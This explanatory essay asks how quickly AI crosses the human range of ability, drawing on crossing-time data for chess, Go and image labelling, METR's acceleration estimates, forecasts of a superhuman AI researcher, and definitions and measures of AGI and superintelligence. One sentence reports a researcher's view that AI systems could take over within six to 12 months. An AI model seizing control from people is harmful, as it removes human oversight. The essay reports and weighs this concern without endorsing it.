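Bostrom used this picture to forecast that AI progress would not stop at human level. In a talk quoted by CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, he imagined AI taking many years of hard work to match a mouse, many more to match a chimpanzee, and more again to match the village idiot, then surpassing the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

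Even if human brains are alike and there is room above the human level, a machine won't necessarily cross the human range quickly, as Grace (2015) argued in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. Suppose some rocket cars reach hundreds of miles an hour and others that look the same barely crawl. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. An inventor whose home-made vehicle is equally slow can't expect to catch up that fast, because it has none of the rocket cars' design. Similarly, the least able person's brain may contain nearly everything that makes a genius possible, plus a few faults. Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet nothing dramatic followed when AI passed the level of the dead long ago.

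The width of the human range depends heavily on how you measure it. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, from the research group where Grace works, cites a 1957 finding that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students, a third of entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. By contrast, a commenter in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a LessWrong discussion, cites 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler, which found that where an ability has a natural unit, as running does, the best person in a thousand is often only two or three times better than the worst.

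Both findings can be true. Suppose one student gets each step of a proof right 95% of the time and another 70% of the time. The difference per step is modest, but the first student gets a ten-step proof right 60% of the time and the second 3%.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts also looked up how long machines took to improve from poor human performance to the best human performance. The dates come from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and companion pages on Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*), draughts (Grace, 2020), StarCraft (Korzekwa, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*) and photographs (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*).

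| Task | Start and end of the crossing | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best human rating | 1957–2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner to about the level of the world champion | About 1956–1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best player | Before 1987–2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to strong professional | 1998–2018 | About 21 |
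| Naming what is in a photograph | Untrained person to trained person | 2012–2015 | 3 |

Computer chess developed in almost exactly the opposite way to Bostrom's railway line. The first complete chess program already played about as well as a human beginner, but programs took another half a century to reach champion level. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest any person has reached. By 2020, after programs had been better than the best humans for 14 years, the top program was rated 3558. That is about 700 points above the human record, or a third of the human range.

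Labelling photographs fits Bostrom's order much better. Machines needed more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to pass a trained one. But AI Impacts had very little data on human performance. The untrained score came from five people, staff and their friends, and the trained score came from one expert annotator, who got 5.1% of the pictures wrong. Hardly anyone practises labelling photographs, so nobody knows how well a champion would do.

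Progress was also slow in medical imaging. Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that software for detecting this eye disease was just below specialist level in 1996 and reached that level in 2016, crossing only the last small part of the human range. (Johnson gives the time as about ten years, but those dates are 20 years apart.)

Slate Star Codex argued in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) that Yudkowsky's argument fits common sense but Grace's data contradict it. The data are strong evidence against a general rule that machines rush through the human range. They are weaker evidence about how long a *general* system would take, because most of the cases are games, where practice explains much of the difference between a beginner and a champion. The number of years also depends on money, hardware and methods,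 so it is a poor measure of how wide the human range is.

Language models are the closest we have to a test of the general case. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein. He added that the part covered so far had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only in 2024. Five years is much longer than a few moments, though still much shorter than chess took.

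Recent progress near the top of the human range has been very fast. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). This 14-month rise seems to fit Bostrom's train metaphor, but it doesn't show how long AI takes to cross the whole human range. Most people would solve none of these problems, so even the model that scored 5% was already far above the average person. The rise happened at or beyond the top of human ability, and in one subject whose answers a computer can check.

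The scale is also a simplification. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that the futurist Ray Kurzweil placed narrow AI below people on a line like Yudkowsky's, even when it outperforms them at its task, because people can do so many more things. A position on the line therefore combines how many things a system can do with how well it does them, and a machine with uneven abilities has no single position.

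### What changes at human level

Human level could matter even if it is an arbitrary point on the scale of intelligence, because of what people do and can no longer do once machines pass it. The top of a riverbank is an arbitrary point on the scale of water levels, but the people who live behind it care a great deal when the river reaches it.

One change is that employers can replace workers, which depends on price as well as ability. Suppose an AI does a bookkeeper's job equally well but costs $400 an hour to run, while the bookkeeper costs $50. The employer would keep the bookkeeper. If the running cost falls fourfold each year, the AI will cost $25 an hour after two years, and the employer could save money by replacing the bookkeeper even though the AI has not improved. AI will become cheaper than workers at different times in different jobs, so an economist looking for the moment when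 AI reached human level would probably find a gradual change lasting years.

Another change, which also needn't come at human level, is that people can no longer check the results by themselves. Checking is often easier than doing. A mathematician can accept a proof that no person could have found if a proof-checking program such as Lean has approved it. In other work, people lose the ability to check much earlier. Most clients can't tell whether their lawyer's advice is right, and the reviewers at the software company that doubled its output stopped reading the code because there was too much of it, even though they could have understood it. The level at which checking fails depends on the subject, the tools and the quantity of work.

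### When AI takes over AI research

AI research is the job that matters most for superintelligence. If AI can do it as well as people can, progress no longer depends on the supply of human researchers, and each generation of systems can speed up work on the next.

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project calls the relevant milestone a "superhuman AI researcher". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human researchers in the world. On 10 November 2026 they all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

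Their main reason for moving the date was METR's investigation of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. METR combined the results of many tests into one index, and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. The share of the speed-up that comes from AI is then:

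speed-up due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland and his colleagues had expected this much acceleration to come later. It is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. But METR also found that under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the rate was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one. At 1.1, the same formula gives a speed-up of 1.08, which would hardly justify a new forecast. The 80% figure is also an acknowledged guess.

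The group's record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the progress they could measure numerically ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. To their credit, they publish these corrections themselves and have moved their dates in both directions, but a forecast that moves by more than a year in three months is an unreliable guide to policy. Others are alarmed too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and has called for a pause.

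Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offered a different reading in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published on the same day as the forecast. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. In their view, AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

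The two sides disagree less about what AI can do today than about what AI research consists of. Most of the tests in METR's index have clear goals and checkable answers. Kapoor and his colleagues would expect rapid progress on such tests, so a doubling there is weak evidence about open-ended work such as choosing what to study. Epoch's experiment, in which leading models fell far short of a recent human invention, supports their caution. But much AI research does produce a measurable result, and a system that is mediocre at choosing experiments might make up for it by running thousands of them.

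The argument that institutions slow the adoption of AI is much stronger for the economy than for AI laboratories. A hospital has regulators, unions, old software and frightened patients, and may take a decade to adopt something that works, whereas an AI company can use its own model the day it finishes training, and its staff are eager to do so. Research inside the laboratories could therefore speed up a great deal while the rest of the world changes slowly, in which case those who expect rapid change and those who expect gradual change would both be partly right. That would be awkward for governments, which would see little sign of the faster research in employment or growth figures.

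### From human level to superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, a paper on what lies beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models are already far better than people at some things.

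Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to meet a much higher bar. It must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually every task that people care about. If tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, an ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

The definition needs a cutoff date such as 2010 because human performance changes over time. People with textbooks, computers and AI can do things that their grandparents couldn't. In chess, AI Impacts suspects that the record human rating is higher than it would have been without chess programs, since the best players now learn from them. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. No machine could ever surpass people who may use any tool, so the definition keeps the threshold fixed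 by allowing them only the tools of 2010.

They also consider an alternative that needs no date, under which a system would count as superintelligent if it did just as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. This may be a far higher bar, since people might usefully contribute to very capable systems for a long time.

A system that matched human experts in every field but surpassed them in none would fall between AGI and ASI, and would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. No person is an expert in everything. To develop a drug, a company needs chemists, statisticians, doctors and patent lawyers, who spend much of their time explaining things to one another and still miss connections between their subjects. A single system with all of that knowledge would not have these gaps. It would be more capable than any individual, though perhaps not more capable than a large,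 well-run team, so it falls short of the full definition of ASI. A policy that treats "expert level in every field" as a modest extension of human level would be misleading.

Software also has advantages besides intelligence. Its owners can copy it, along with everything it has learned, and run it faster on better computers. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if AI stopped improving at human level, the number of human-level workers a company could afford would still rise a thousandfold every five years. They therefore think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts what many copies can do together. They are much less sure how fast it will progress,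 because good training data may run out, research may get harder, and experiments on living organisms are limited by the speed of biological processes.

### Measures that do without people

If human level is an awkward unit, a scale that isn't based on people would help. The best-known is the 2007 formula by Legg and Hutter, who also worked on *From AGI to ASI*. For each computable environment, it takes the reward an agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies it by 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. The agent's score is the sum of the results.

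A toy world has only two environments, each a box with two buttons. In the first, the left button always gives a reward, and the shortest program for this environment is 2 bits long. In the second, the button that gives a reward changes according to a pattern, and the shortest program is 5 bits long. (Both lengths are invented.) The weights are 2⁻² = 1/4 and 2⁻⁵ = 1/32.

| Agent | Reward when left always pays (weight 1/4) | Reward when the button follows a pattern (weight 1/32) | Score |
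|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.266 |
| Learns from its mistakes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.253 |

The stubborn agent scores higher because the simple environment counts eight times as much and the learner wastes a few presses finding out how it works. If we add the mirror image of the first box, in which the right button always gives a reward, its program is also 2 bits long. The stubborn agent gets no reward there and stays at 0.266, while the learner rises to 0.478. Adding more environments to the sum favors learning over fixed habits. A person's score would be calculated the same way, and the formula would not treat it as special.

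The real sum has infinitely many terms, and even a single *K* usually can't be determined. Writing a 500-bit program that simulates an environment proves that the environment's complexity is at most 500 bits. But proving that no shorter program would work requires running all the shorter ones to see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones.

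The score also depends on the programming language. If a language had a short command for the pattern in the second box, that box's *K* might fall from 5 to 2. In the original world of two boxes, the learner would then beat the stubborn agent by 0.45 to 0.375. Genewein and colleagues warn that this dependence may matter in practice, although theorists often treat it as harmless because a program of fixed length can translate between any two languages. They use the formula only to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum. Its theoretical upper end is an ideal agent called AIXI, which nobody can build because it too is incomputable. Neither AGI nor ASI is a precise point on that continuum.

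A more practical proposal is to measure how fast a system improves itself. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) defines a coefficient for this, the growth in ability per unit of resources the system itself decides to spend. That is close to what people worried about AI research want to know. But the rest of the scale still uses people as markers. For instance, some ratings top out at the performance of an expert team. Chojecki has also tried the scale only on synthetic data.

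Unsolved problems make a more vivid test, because a model can't have simply remembered the answers and the difficulty isn't capped at what the best person can do. AI solved several in 2026. Genewein and colleagues list results including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the fluid-flow proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On that one problem, thousands of agents competed with decades of human effort, which resembles the contest in the definition of ASI, but ASI would have to win on virtually every problem.

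This measure still depends partly on people, since "unsolved" means that no person has solved the problem. The word covers both famous problems that hundreds of experts have tried to solve and obscure ones that three people have looked at, though the famous ones are a much harder test. Outside mathematics, it can also take years to find out whether a proposed solution works.

With its "time horizon", METR still measures models against people but tries to extend the scale upwards. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which means six- to eightfold growth a year.

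If the tasks AI can complete double in length every four months, a limit of one working day today would become 512 working days, or about two years of work, in three years. To test that, METR would have to pay people to spend two years on each task. A task that no person can do has no human completion time, so the scale stops working where superintelligence would begin. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) ran into a version of this problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had used time horizons to forecast when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, and concluded that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does.

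They now prefer to track how much faster programmers work with AI than without it. If programmers are 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. Doubling the gain to 1 means they are twice as fast, and doubling it again to 2 means they are three times as fast. This measure works however good the AI gets, as long as there are still programmers to time.

### Scoring people and machines together

A measure of that kind assesses what people can do with AI, and some researchers think most tests should do the same. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of comparing a machine with a person and calling the problem solved when the machine wins. They argue that tests influence what developers build, so these tests steer developers towards replacing people. They would rather test people and AI working together, and measure the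 quality of the result, what the person learned and whether the person stayed in control.

This matters for more than kindness to workers. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment in which making an AI more accurate could make the team of person and AI perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. In a study of creative work, a language model brought novices closer to expert quality when it commented on what people had written, but made experts' work worse when it wrote for them. Testing the model alone would have missed both effects. It would also underestimate some dangers, since a person who wants to make a biological weapon would be working with the model too.

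A developer can run a standard test on a new model overnight, but recruiting and observing people takes weeks and costs more. Kulveit and colleagues suggest cheap tests of the AI alone for early screening, simulated people for the next stage, and real people only for systems that are nearly ready for release. They admit that simulated people don't get tired or make the full range of human mistakes, which is a serious gap in a test of whether people will notice errors. They also accept that testing the machine alone remains essential for a self-driving car.

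Team scores would also let us apply the alternative definition of superintelligence, which needs no date. The team's score minus the AI's score measures how much people still add, and a system would qualify once that difference had fallen to zero across virtually all tasks. The difference is already close to zero in correspondence chess, but it was still well above zero in the "mystery" medical cases.
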